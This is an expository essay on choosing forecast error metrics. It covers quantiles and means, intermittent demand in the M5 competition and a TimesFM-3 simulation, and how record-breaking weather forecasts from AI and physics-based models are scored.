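Many forecasters get no instructions about what their single prediction should represent. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) studied a US survey whose respondents give single predictions of inflation and GDP growth and also assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes. They argue that when people are asked only for their "best" prediction, some may report their mean, some their median or mode, and some a quantile, because they mind one kind of error more than the other. Most of the survey's predictions were close to the centre of the respondent's own distribution. The rest tended to be more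 favourable about the economy than the same person's mean, median or mode. An evaluator who saw only the single predictions could mistake this for poor forecasting, even if the underlying probabilities were good.

The M5 competition of 2020 handled this well. Teams had to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart's daily unit sales, from single products in single stores up to totals for all ten stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The organisers chose a weighted form of RMSSE, which targets the mean, and posted the rules when they released the data on 3 March, almost four months before the final ranking. Until the end of May, teams could submit up to five entries a day and see their scores for a hidden four-week period. They then forecast the next four weeks without any feedback, and those forecasts decided the ranking.

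### Stock, when running out costs more than having some left

Take the shop that sells 10, 20 or 60 units, each with a probability of one third. Suppose that each unit it runs short costs $4 and each unit left over costs $1. The manager can think about one unit at a time. An extra unit is worth stocking if $4 times the chance that somebody buys it is more than $1 times the chance that nobody does, and this is true whenever the chance of a sale is above 20%. She should therefore stock up to the 80% quantile. With $c_u$ for the cost of a missing unit and $c_o$ for the cost of a spare one, the quantile she needs is

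$$\alpha=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8.$$

In this shop, the 21st unit and every unit after it up to the 60th sells with a probability of one third, so she should stock 60. This is what she would pay on average for following the winner under each metric:

| Units stocked | Metric that rewards this forecast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | MAPE | $80.00 |
| 20 | MAE | $56.67 |
| 30 | MSE | $50.00 |
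| 60 | Pinball loss at 0.8 | $30.00 |

If the shop uses the forecaster with the lowest MAE, it pays nearly twice as much as necessary. The pinball loss at 0.8 is exactly one fifth of the shop's cost, so it ranks all forecasters, even those far from optimal, by how much money they would save.

Managers rarely know these costs precisely, and they may not need to. In this example, the best order is 60 whenever a missing unit costs more than twice as much as a spare one, and 20 when it costs between half and twice as much.

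Some costs don't grow in proportion to the error, such as when any shortage triggers an expensive emergency delivery. In that case the evaluator can use the cost itself as the metric, since a metric is only a rule that assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. *Error measures* suggests simulating the steps that turn forecasts into decisions, even in a simplified form, because a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the supplier ships only boxes of 60, forecasts of 20 and 30 lead to the same order and are equally good.

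### Totals and budgets

A budget adds up many forecasts, so it needs forecasts of the mean, because the means of the parts always add up to the mean of the total. The same isn't generally true of medians. Suppose a company owns two of these shops and their sales are independent. The total can be 20, 30, 40, 70, 80 or 120, with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Its mean is 60, which is the sum of the two shops' means. Its median is 70, but the two shops' medians add up to only 40.

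For a hundred such shops, the medians add up to 2,000 units. Total sales would average 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 216, so a budget based on the medians would almost certainly be much too low. The forecasts that minimise MAPE would add up to 1,000.

The mean of total sales is the sum of the individual means even when sales in different places are correlated, but the median of the total depends on the correlation. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* shows this with the two products described earlier, which have gamma-distributed demand and medians that add up to 3.36. The best forecast of their total under MAE is 3.42 when the demands are strongly positively correlated and 3.83 when they are strongly negatively correlated. The best forecast under MAPE rises from 1.67 to 3.56, and under MSE it is 4 in both cases. A planner who has only the product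 medians therefore can't work out the median of the total.

A metric that rewards the mean can still pick the wrong forecast for a budget if the evaluator scores each month instead of the total. For the demand that alternates between 10 and 12, *Error measures* compares a flat forecast of 11 with one that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5. The alternating forecast has the lower monthly MSE, 0.25 against 1, but it predicts 105 units over the ten months when customers buy 110. The flat forecast gets the total exactly right. Consistency guarantees only that the ideal forecast has the best expected score, and neither of these forecasts is ideal. A company that plans production month by month should prefer the alternating forecast, but scoring the totals would show that the flat one is better for a ten-month budget.

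*Error measures* also gives a simple warning sign for this kind of drift, the tracking signal, which is the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE. By a common rule of thumb, a value that stays outside the range −4 to 4 is evidence of bias.

### A typical case

Sometimes people use a forecast only to learn what is typical, not to calculate totals or place orders. A patient who asks how long the wait will be probably wants to know how long an ordinary patient waits. The median describes that, and one person who waits nine hours barely affects it. For the shop, the median of 20 describes an ordinary day better than the mean of 30, because the shop sells fewer than 30 on two days out of three.

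Problems arise when someone makes forecasts for one purpose and uses them for another. For example, a retailer who wants a model for ordinary days can use GIFT-Eval's MASE column directly, but one who is setting budgets needs accurate mean forecasts, which MASE measures only indirectly.

### Numbers that no metric can reward alone

A user may reasonably want the variance of a forecaster's distribution, her expected loss in the worst cases or the mode of a continuous quantity, but none of these is elicitable, meaning that no error metric gives the forecaster her best expected score only when she reports the quantity truthfully.

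**Variance.** The workaround is to ask for the mean as well. If a forecaster reports a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, the evaluator can use

$$S=(m-y)^2+\bigl(v+m^2-y^2\bigr)^2.$$

The first term rewards the correct mean. The average of $Y^2$ equals the variance plus the squared mean, so the second term is smallest on average when $v+m^2$ equals that average. For the shop, the best report is $m=30$ and $v=467$. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, credit the general idea to Osband, and *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) builds scores for several quantities in the same way, by summing one score per quantity. The second term is usually far larger than the first, so an evaluator may want to give it a small weight, and any positive weight leaves the best report unchanged.

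Suppose a bank wants to forecast its average loss in the worst half of cases. One investment always loses 10, and another loses 20 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so this average is 10 for both. If a fair coin decides which investment the bank holds, the bank loses 20 with probability 1/8, 10 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, and the average over the worst half is 12.5. Because the two investments have the same average but their mixture has a different one, no error metric can reliably reward correct forecasts of this average on its own. The same argument ruled out a metric for the variance alone.

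Asking for the matching quantile along with the average loss in the worst cases solves the problem, because the quantile marks where the worst cases begin. The two investments have the same average loss in their worst half but different medians, 10 and 0, so their correct forecasts now differ. Gneiting had written that it was unclear how to compare forecasts of the average loss alone. Fissler and Ziegel proved that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions, disproving a conjecture that such pairs generally couldn't be elicitable.

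For counts, an evaluator can reward forecasts of the mode by giving a penalty of 1 for any miss and 0 for an exact hit, since the forecaster then does best by naming the most likely value. For a continuous quantity, the chance of an exact hit is zero, so every forecast gets the same expected score. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no other metric works either, even if every distribution is continuous and has a single peak. An earlier proof relied on distributions with tall spikes that held almost no probability, which are rare in practice.

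The newer proof uses two distributions that are almost flat between 0 and 10, one with a slight peak at 3 and the other with a slight peak at 7. A metric that rewards the mode has to prefer a report of 3 for the first and 7 for the second. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat one, so 3 and 7 must have equal expected scores under it. The same is true for every flat range that includes both reports. Combining the results for all such ranges shows that the metric has to treat all reports alike, so it can't reward the mode.

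Asking forecasters for extra numbers doesn't solve the problem of scoring the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that, under a technical condition, no short list of elicitable numbers is enough to compute it. The Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Report, for instance, gave a mean, a median and a mode. A reader could score the mean with squared error and the median with absolute error, but had no such metric for the mode.

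An evaluator who wants the most likely value can count a forecast as a hit whenever it lands within a distance $c$ of the outcome. The best report is then the midpoint of the interval of length $2c$ that holds the most probability. Gneiting describes a version from survival analysis that counts a prediction of two months as accurate if the patient dies between one and four months later. The user should choose the tolerance, because they know how much error is acceptable.

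### Asking for the whole distribution

An evaluator can avoid much of this by asking for a full predictive distribution and extracting the number that each use needs. From the shop's three probabilities, the evaluator can get 60 for the stock order, 30 for the budget, 20 for a typical day and, if MAPE is required, 10. By one of Gneiting's theorems, this is fair, because forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their distribution if the evaluator extracts the functional that the metric rewards.

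The M5 organisers ran a second contest partly along these lines. They asked for the median and four prediction intervals, or nine quantiles per forecast, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page. Some software automates the extraction. AutoGluon, an open-source forecasting library, marks sMAPE as a metric that the median optimises, but this is only an approximation because sMAPE's optimal forecast isn't generally the median.

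Full distributions take more work to produce and check. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two-thirds of the time-series foundation models they surveyed produce only point forecasts or a fixed type of distribution for each future step. Neither is enough to answer questions about a whole week, such as the chance that total demand exceeds a warehouse's capacity, because the answer depends on whether busy days tend to come together. The most flexible models generate many complete possible futures. This takes more computing and storage, and estimating rare outcomes requires a lot of these futures. Later versions of Chronos, one such model, gave up this flexibility to predict quantiles instead, and its developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

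Many models forecast only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, which leaves out the far tail, where much of a skewed quantity's mean comes from. For the lognormal distribution in the earlier table, the average of those nine quantiles is 1.33, while the true mean is 1.65. A budget based on that average would be about a fifth too low even if every quantile were perfect. The nine quantiles are also little help for a stock decision that needs the 99% level.

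Scores for distributions are also harder to explain to the people who pay for the forecasts. For totals, the evaluator has to score how the parts vary together, and there are still few good metrics for that. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* warns that the commonly used logarithmic score can give a better score to a distribution that breaks the adding-up rule than to the correct one.

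### Should forecasts that must add up ever be scored on MAE?

Large retailers usually require coherent forecasts, meaning that the product forecasts add up to the store forecast and the store forecasts add up to the region's. Stephan Kolassa argues in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* that only MSE, RMSE and close relatives make sense for coherent forecasts. He points out that nobody expects 95% quantiles to add up, and that the forecasts MAE and MAPE reward generally don't either. He makes an exception for MAE and MASE when the distributions are symmetric, but notes that the distribution of one product's daily sales in one shop usually isn't. He also questions whether forecasts need to be coherent, since decisions at different levels may call for forecasts that don't add up.

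His argument is sound, but squared error isn't the only metric that rewards the mean. The other metrics in Savage's family do too, including Poisson deviance, so forecasts that are optimal under it also add up.

Some practitioners keep MAE anyway, mainly because store managers understand it and because a few extreme days may determine which of two models ranks higher under squared error.

How much to worry about extreme values depends on where they come from. Hodson (2022) argues that neither RMSE nor MAE is inherently better, because RMSE is optimal for normally distributed errors and MAE for Laplacian ones, which have a sharper peak and fatter tails. Both distributions are symmetric, so a metric that reacts less to extremes can give a steadier ranking without changing the target. In the shop, though, the 60-unit days account for two-thirds of the units it sells, so treating them as outliers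 would mean ignoring most of the business. If an extreme value is a typing error, the evaluator should correct the data.

For skewed quantities, an evaluator can reduce the influence of extremes and still reward the mean. With Poisson deviance, a given miss counts for less when the forecast is high, and the metric also works when sales are zero. For quantities that are always positive, Gneiting discusses a metric called QLIKE,

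$$S(x,y)=\frac{y}{x}-\log\frac{y}{x}-1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. He reports that Patton and Sheppard recommend it for forecasts of market volatility because it is better at detecting real differences between forecasters.

Neither metric is as easy to explain as MAE. A retailer can use one of them to choose its models and still tell store managers the average miss in units, as long as that average doesn't influence the choice. It can also report the gap between forecast and actual totals over a quarter, which is as easy to understand as MAE and measures what the budget depends on.

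## Checking a winning score against trivial forecasts: demand with many zeros

Many products sell nothing on most days, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand. Spare parts are the classic case, because customers may order a given part only a few times a year. Whenever the chance of a sale is below one half, median demand is zero, so MAE, MASE and WAPE all reward predicting no sales. *Error measures* illustrates this with three products whose demand follows Poisson distributions averaging 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The third sells twelve times as much as the first, but the best forecast under MAE is zero for all three.

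A shop that followed such forecasts would never stock anything. A low MASE also becomes hard to interpret, because the model may have learned a lot about demand or may just be forecasting close to zero. The easiest way to find out is to score a forecast of zero on the same data.

### Why the M5 competition used squared errors

MASE became popular for intermittent demand partly because evaluators can compute it on series with zeros, an advantage that *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* stressed. But a metric that can be computed on such series can still reward a useless forecast.

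The organisers of the M5 competition anticipated this problem. The previous contest, M4, had combined MASE with sMAPE, but M5 was the first of the contests to include intermittent series. Makridakis and colleagues explain that they based their metric on squared errors because absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero, while the contest was about average sales. Teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 combinations of product and store, and the organisers added these up to get the forecasts for every higher level. With an absolute-error metric, a team could have scored well on many individual products with forecasts that added up to almost no sales for the whole company.

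M5 also had 24 benchmark methods, some of them very simple. Only 48.4% of the 5,507 teams beat the naive forecast, and 7.5% beat the best benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. A leaderboard without the benchmarks would not have shown this.

In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) measured how much a ranking changes between similar datasets and found M5's setup less reliable than other measures. Still, a more reliable metric that rewarded forecasting zero would have been worse for this contest.

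Papers still disagree about which metric to use for demand with many zeros. *The cost of ensembling*, a recent paper on retail forecasting, follows M5 and uses RMSSE because forecasting the median minimizes absolute error. *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting* calls MASE well suited to intermittent demand. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) reports that 24% of GIFT-Eval's forecast windows contain at least 40% zeros, so the benchmark's MASE scores are also affected.

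### A simulation with a known answer

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. In *TimesFM-3*, Jain and Sen (2026) name retail among the uses of this model family and report that the new model leads three public benchmarks. For each future period, the model outputs nine deciles, the quantiles from 10% to 90%, and its point forecast is the median.

A few weeks later, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared it with classical methods in *Foundation or Formula?*, using data they had generated themselves because a foundation model may have seen public test data during training. They cite a survey of 401 evaluation datasets, only about 6% of which had never appeared in any model's training data.

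Their series come from nine known processes. Some follow a standard statistical model exactly, which favours the classical methods. Others have a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out or intermittent demand. They generated 200 series from each process at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 past values, for 7,200 series in total. Every method then forecast the next 12 values.

In the intermittent process, a sale happens in each period with a probability of 0.3, and its size is 1 plus a Poisson number with a mean of 4, so the average sale is 5 units. About 70% of the values are zero, the mean is 1.5 and the median is 0. The expected absolute error is 1.50 for a forecast of zero and 2.11 for a forecast of the true mean, which is 40% higher. On RMSE, the mean forecast has the lower error, at 2.54 compared with 2.95 for zero. The periods are independent, so a forecaster can learn how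 often sales happen and how large they tend to be, but not when the next one will come.

Ebrahim and colleagues froze their protocol on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before they saved the first forecasts. The protocol fixed the processes, methods, metrics and five hypotheses, one of which was that TimesFM-3 would beat every classical method on intermittent demand. They kept it in their own archive and published it a day later, so readers have to trust their account of the timing.

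The team added the specialist methods for intermittent demand and the forecast of zero after seeing the first results, and logged them as departures from the protocol. Late additions often warrant suspicion, because researchers can keep trying analyses until one supports their argument. A forecast of zero leaves little room for this, since it has no settings to adjust.

### The forecast that beat the winner

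In the planned comparison, TimesFM-3's MASE on intermittent demand was 21.7% to 26.5% lower than that of the best general-purpose method, depending on the length of the series. But on RMSSE, it did worse than every method except the naive forecast.

TimesFM-3 had a much lower average MASE than the naive forecast, but the naive forecast was slightly more accurate on 64.5% to 72.0% of the individual series. The likely reason is that the last observed value on this process is zero about 70% of the time. On those series the naive forecast predicts zero and tends to be more accurate. On the others it repeats a positive sale twelve times, and the resulting large errors raise its average MASE.

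The team then added six specialist methods. The best known is Croston's method, which separately estimates the typical size of a sale and the typical gap between sales. TimesFM-3 beat all six on MASE at all four lengths, each time by a statistically significant margin. But all six beat it on RMSSE, scoring 0.694 to 0.769 against TimesFM-3's 0.774 to 0.806.

Finally, they scored a forecast of zero for every period, and it had the lowest MASE of all at every length. The ranges below cover the four lengths:

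| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias | Periods in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero every time | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 | −91 to −81 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 | −81 to −74 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of deciles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 | −10 to −4 |
| Mean of past values | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 | −13 to −3 |
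| Croston's method, bias-adjusted | 0.921 to 1.025 | 0.694 to 0.763 | −0.04 to 0.05 | −7 to 2 |

This also affects the headline count from the study's planned comparison, in which TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. Four of those wins were on intermittent demand, and a forecast of zero would have had a lower MASE in all four.

### The same model with a different summary

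The second and third rows of the table come from the same model and the same predicted distributions. They differ only in the point forecast, which is the median in the second row and the average of the nine deciles in the third. With the median, TimesFM-3 loses to all six specialists on RMSSE but beats them all on MASE. With the average, it matches the best specialist on RMSSE and is roughly level with the six on MASE.

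Switching from the median to the mean of the deciles changed the average MASE by 0.01 or less on seven of the nine processes. Besides the process with many zeros, the only exception was the one with a sudden jump, where the average MASE rose from 0.835 to 0.875. The small changes elsewhere fit the earlier result that the mean and the median coincide for symmetric distributions.

The average of the deciles only roughly approximates the mean. On the intermittent process, seven of the true deciles are zero and the other two are 4 and 6, so all nine average 1.11, well below the true mean of 1.5. TimesFM-3's deciles averaged close to 1.5, so they must have been too high overall, which happened to help. For a part that sells in fewer than one period in ten, a perfect model's nine deciles would all be zero, and so would their average. An evaluator would then need the model's own mean or a large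 set of simulated outcomes.

### Bias and empty shelves

The bias column shows the average of forecast minus outcome, divided by the same scale as MASE. When the forecast is always zero, every error is zero or negative, so the bias is the negative of the MASE. TimesFM-3's median forecasts are nearly as biased, falling short of demand by about four-fifths or more. The mean of its deciles has almost no bias.

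"Periods in stock" converts the same errors into a stock level. It assumes that a warehouse receives exactly the forecast amount each period and ships whatever customers order. The metric adds up the stock at the end of each of the 12 periods, counting unmet orders as negative stock, and divides the total by average demand so that products of different sizes can be compared. If the warehouse receives nothing, its stock falls by about one period's demand each period, so the score is roughly −(1 + 2 + … + 12), or −78. TimesFM-3's median forecasts score between −81 and −74, so a warehouse that relied on them would run about as short as one that never ordered anything.

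The bias counts a shortage the same whenever it occurs. Over twelve periods, periods in stock counts a shortage in the first period twelve times, because it lasts until the end, and a shortage in the last period once.

### What TimesFM-3 learned about demand

TimesFM-3's median forecast was correctly close to zero because the true median is zero, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned nothing about intermittent demand. A better test is whether its whole predictive distribution beats a simple one.

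TimesFM-3 had a slightly higher pinball loss over all nine deciles than a trivial forecast at every length. Its loss of 0.288 to 0.325 was about 15% lower than that of the classical methods in the planned comparison, but those methods get their quantiles from a normal distribution, which gives some probability to negative sales. The team therefore also tried a trivial forecast of the distribution, the deciles of the past values, which scored 0.282 to 0.314. A statistical model built for intermittent demand also beat TimesFM-3 at every length.

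TimesFM-3 estimated roughly the right distribution from as few as 24 past values of a series it hadn't been trained on, but it did no better than a forecast based on counting how often each value had occurred. Its training may have included similar patterns, because Google trained it partly on synthetic series, and such collections contain sparse spikes much like those this process produces. The four other foundation models in the study behaved similarly.

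Simple counting suits the simulated process particularly well because its periods are independent and its demand distribution never changes. Real sales respond to prices, weekdays and promotions, and Jain and Sen designed TimesFM-3 to take planned promotions into account. The simulation can't show whether this ability gives TimesFM-3 an advantage on real intermittent demand. The result also doesn't carry over to the other processes. In the main 12-step comparison, TimesFM-3's MASE was never more than 1.31 times the best method's, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's MASE on at least one process. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, however, one classical method had a smaller worst-case ratio than TimesFM-3.

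### Percentage errors on the same data

MAPE can't resolve this because it is undefined when an outcome is zero. The chance of a sale in all 12 future periods is about one in two million, and every intermittent series in the study contained a zero. The study's MAPE appendix therefore excludes the process on which the metrics disagree most.

Some evaluators get around this by skipping the periods without sales, as *A two stage statistical framework for cold start spare part demand forecasting* does. *Error measures* objects that this treats forecasts of 100 and 1,000 as equally good when nothing is sold. Skipping these periods also changes the optimal forecast. On the simulated process, the forecast that minimises MAPE over the periods with sales is 4, although average demand is 1.5, so a retailer that ordered 4 units every period would accumulate unsold stock.

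When the outcome is zero, Ebrahim and colleagues' sMAPE is 0% for a forecast of exactly zero and 200% for any other forecast, whether it is 0.01 or 100. TimesFM-3 scored between 192% and 199%, the worst of the six methods in the planned comparison, probably because many of its forecasts were close to zero but not exactly zero. The naive forecast scored best, at 84% to 87%. Always forecasting zero would average about 60%, since its error would be 200% in the 30% of periods with sales and 0% in the rest.

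The appendix also reports that MAPE and MASE rank the methods differently on one of the seasonal processes. MAPE ranks the seasonal naive forecast first at 2.36%, TimesFM-3 second at 2.80% and automatic ARIMA, which searches a standard family of statistical models for the best fit, third at 2.86%. MASE ranks automatic ARIMA first for every series length from 48 up. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to MAPE treating forecasts that are too high differently from forecasts that are too low.

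The reported numbers suggest that the ranking changed because of the pooling instead. The MAPE values are averages over all four lengths, including the shortest, where automatic ARIMA did badly. Averaging MASE over the same four lengths gives 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for automatic ARIMA, the same order as under MAPE. The other three methods also keep their places. The series run at a level of about 100 and the leading methods have errors of a few per cent, so dividing by the outcome barely changes the weight of each error. An evaluator who compares two metrics should first make sure that both average over the same cases.

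### Three checks before believing a win

A winning score can be checked by scoring trivial forecasts on the same data. For a point forecast, these are zero, the mean of the past values and the last observed value. For a full distribution, they are the quantiles of the past values. This takes a few lines of code and no training. If one of them matches the winning model, the win isn't evidence of skill on that data, however many other methods the model has beaten. TimesFM-3 won all 24 of its comparisons with specialists but still scored worse than a forecast of zero. This was possible because the specialists were forecasting the mean on a metric that rewards the median.

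**One check is to score another summary of the same model's distribution**, such as its mean instead of its median. If the ranking changes, the original ranking partly reflected the choice of summary. Schoess and von Wangenheim tested whether forecasts from 12 foundation models, including TimesFM-3, could be used to identify which future periods were most likely to contain any activity. The data covered shop sales, online purchases, taxi pickups and web traffic. Seven of the models report the median, which is zero whether the chance of activity is 1% or 49%. On four of the five datasets, these seven models' forecasts stayed near zero for the whole 64-period window in 11% to 54% of cases, although every window contained some activity. Using the average of the predicted quantiles instead of the median improved the ranking of periods for most of these models.

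A developer could abuse this check by trying several summaries and publishing whichever wins. The evaluator should decide which summary the forecast's use requires and treat the others as diagnostics.

**Signed bias is worth reporting** because MASE and RMSSE don't show whether a forecast is too high or too low. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 forecasting methods on a logistics company's spare parts, where 70% of monthly values were zero. The company is judged on whether it fills orders completely, so they replayed 20,330 real orders with stock levels set from each method's forecasts. Methods that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank lower on filling orders completely (rank correlation −0.555). The most accurate methods had little bias or forecast too low, while the specialist methods forecast too much in periods without demand and so kept more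 parts in stock. They used a non-standard version of MASE, so their accuracy ranks may not match those from the usual one.

They also corrected a bias in Chronos-2, another foundation model, without retraining it, and the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%. But this measure leaves out the cost of stocking parts that nobody buys, so a method that always forecasts too much will score well on it. A company that pays for storage should weigh the cost of forecasting too much against the cost of forecasting too little, as in the earlier stock example.

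## Comparing models trained for different targets: AI and physics-based weather forecasts

TimesFM-3 outputs a distribution, so an evaluator can score either its mean or its median, but a weather model that outputs a single forecast can only be scored on that forecast. An AI weather model trained on MSE predicts something close to the mean of the possible outcomes, because the mean minimizes expected MSE. A physics-based model produces one possible future state by solving the equations of air motion forward in time from an estimate of the current atmosphere. Studies published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which kind of model forecasts extreme weather better, and much of the disagreement comes from their metrics.

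### Smooth maps and the double penalty

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain tomorrow on one of two neighbouring map cells, each equally likely. These are the squared errors, summed over both cells, for three possible forecasts:

| Forecast (left, right) | Storm falls on the left | Storm falls on the right | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm, 0 mm | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 mm, 0 mm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
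| 5 mm, 5 mm | 50 | 50 | **50** |

When a storm is equally likely to drop 10 mm of rain on either of two grid cells, a forecast that puts it in the wrong cell is penalized twice, once for rain that didn't fall and once for rain it missed. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Because of it, a realistic map with the storm in one cell has the same expected squared error, summed over the cells, as a dry map (100). Forecasting 5 mm in both cells halves that error to 50, although that outcome can't happen. With three equally likely cells, putting the storm in one of them is worse than forecasting no rain, with an expected error of 133 compared with 100.

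The same thing happens with any uncertain quantity. Imagine a perfect physics model whose single run $X$ is a random draw from the true distribution of the outcome $Y$, so that the two are independent and share a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=2\sigma^2,$$

while a forecast of the mean has an expected squared error of only $\sigma^2$. The perfect physics model would have an RMSE 41% higher than a perfect mean forecast.

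In the ten-day wind forecasts collected for *WP-MIP*, every AI model had too little energy in weather features smaller than about 2,000 km. The model from the China Meteorological Administration had the lowest temperature RMSE after day 7, but it lost energy even in features around 8,000 km across, and its forecasts resembled the average of many runs. Its developers had fine-tuned it on errors up to ten days ahead, when much of the weather is unpredictable. The German weather service trained its AI model only on three-hour steps. That model kept the most small-scale detail, but its errors grew faster. Hybrid models, which steer a physics model towards an AI model's large-scale forecast, restored the detail, but their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 K higher than that of the AI model that guided them.

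A smooth map is right for someone who needs the mean, but it is a poor basis for warnings, because a forecast of 5 mm in both cells never triggers a flood warning set at 8 mm.

### Scoring only the records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. Their physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most AI weather models train. From it they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every map cell on land outside Antarctica. ERA5 contains 162,751 heat records for 2020, counting each cell and time separately.

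Over all cases, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi had a lower temperature RMSE than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES outperformed every AI model at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the previous record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) said in a press release that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

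With $t_i$ for the old record in case $i$, the squared version of their metric for heat and wind is

$$\text{owMSE}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i>t_i\}\,(x_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i>t_i\}}.$$

For cold records, the inequality reverses. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, call this the outcome-weighted MSE. Zhongwei Zhang was also the first author of the earlier study.

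Scoring forecasts only on days that break a record, the days people worry about, can reward predicting records too often, because nobody knows in advance which days will break one. Suppose a place has a record of 38 °C, and tomorrow will be 30 °C with probability 90% and 40 °C with probability 10%. Forecasting the mean, 31 °C, on every such day gives an ordinary MSE of 9. This forecast misses by 9 degrees on the days that break the record, so its outcome-weighted MSE is 81. Forecasting 40 °C every time gives an ordinary MSE of 90 but an outcome-weighted MSE of zero.

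Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). When people check forecasts only for disasters, the forecaster has to choose between an honest forecast and an exaggerated one that looks better. Under the outcome-weighted MSE with a fixed threshold $t$, the optimal forecast is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Y>t]$, the average outcome when the extreme event happens, however unlikely the event is.

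Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days also produces errors that grow with the record margin, even when the forecasts are sound. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a forecaster correctly reports the mean each time. Her forecasts are too low by 3.1 degrees on average on days above 37 °C, and by 4.7 degrees on days above 39 °C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against treating the growing errors as proof that AI models can't extrapolate. Such a limit could produce these errors, but the errors don't prove that it exists.

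### Counting false alarms

The threshold-weighted MSE keeps every case but ignores whatever happens below the record. Write $u$ for the forecast minus the record and $v$ for the outcome minus the record. For heat and wind, each case scores

$$s(u,v)=\begin{cases}(u-v)^2 & \text{hit: } u>0,\ v>0\\ v^2 & \text{miss: } u\le 0,\ v>0\\ u^2-2uv & \text{false alarm: } u>0,\ v\le 0\\ 0 & \text{no record forecast or observed.}\end{cases}$$

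This metric comes from Taggart and belongs to Savage's family of metrics for the mean, with a curve $\phi$ that is flat up to the record and quadratic beyond it. In the example above, it gives the 31 °C forecast an expected score of 0.4 and the 40 °C forecast 32.4.

The metric penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the forecast is 2 degrees above the record and the outcome is 2 degrees below it, the score is 12. If the forecast is 2 degrees below and the outcome 2 degrees above, the score is 4. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases. Forecasting the mean gives the best expected score, so forecasting a record helps only when the mean is above the record. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of deadly heat will usually score best by forecasting none, even though an emergency planner needs the warning. The metric also arguably favours AI models trained on squared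 error, since that training already pushes their forecasts towards the mean.

The potential CRPS is meant to avoid the need to choose a target. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) use isotonic distributional regression to turn each model's single forecasts into predictive distributions. This method uses the outcomes in the test data to find the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject to the rule that a higher forecast can't get a lower distribution. The potential CRPS is that lowest average.

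For example, if a model forecast 35 °C on ten days and the temperature reached 38 °C on seven of them and 41 °C on three, each of those forecasts becomes a 70% chance of 38 °C and a 30% chance of 41 °C, unless the ordering rule forces a change. It no longer matters that 35 °C was too low, because only the order of a model's forecasts counts. Adding 5 degrees to all of them, or doubling them, leaves the potential CRPS unchanged.

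Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated cases of a skewed weather quantity. Three forecasters had identical information and reported different summaries of it. The lowest value in each column is in bold, except where all three tie:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Pinball loss at 0.9 | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 | 3.52 |
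| 0.9 quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** | 3.52 |

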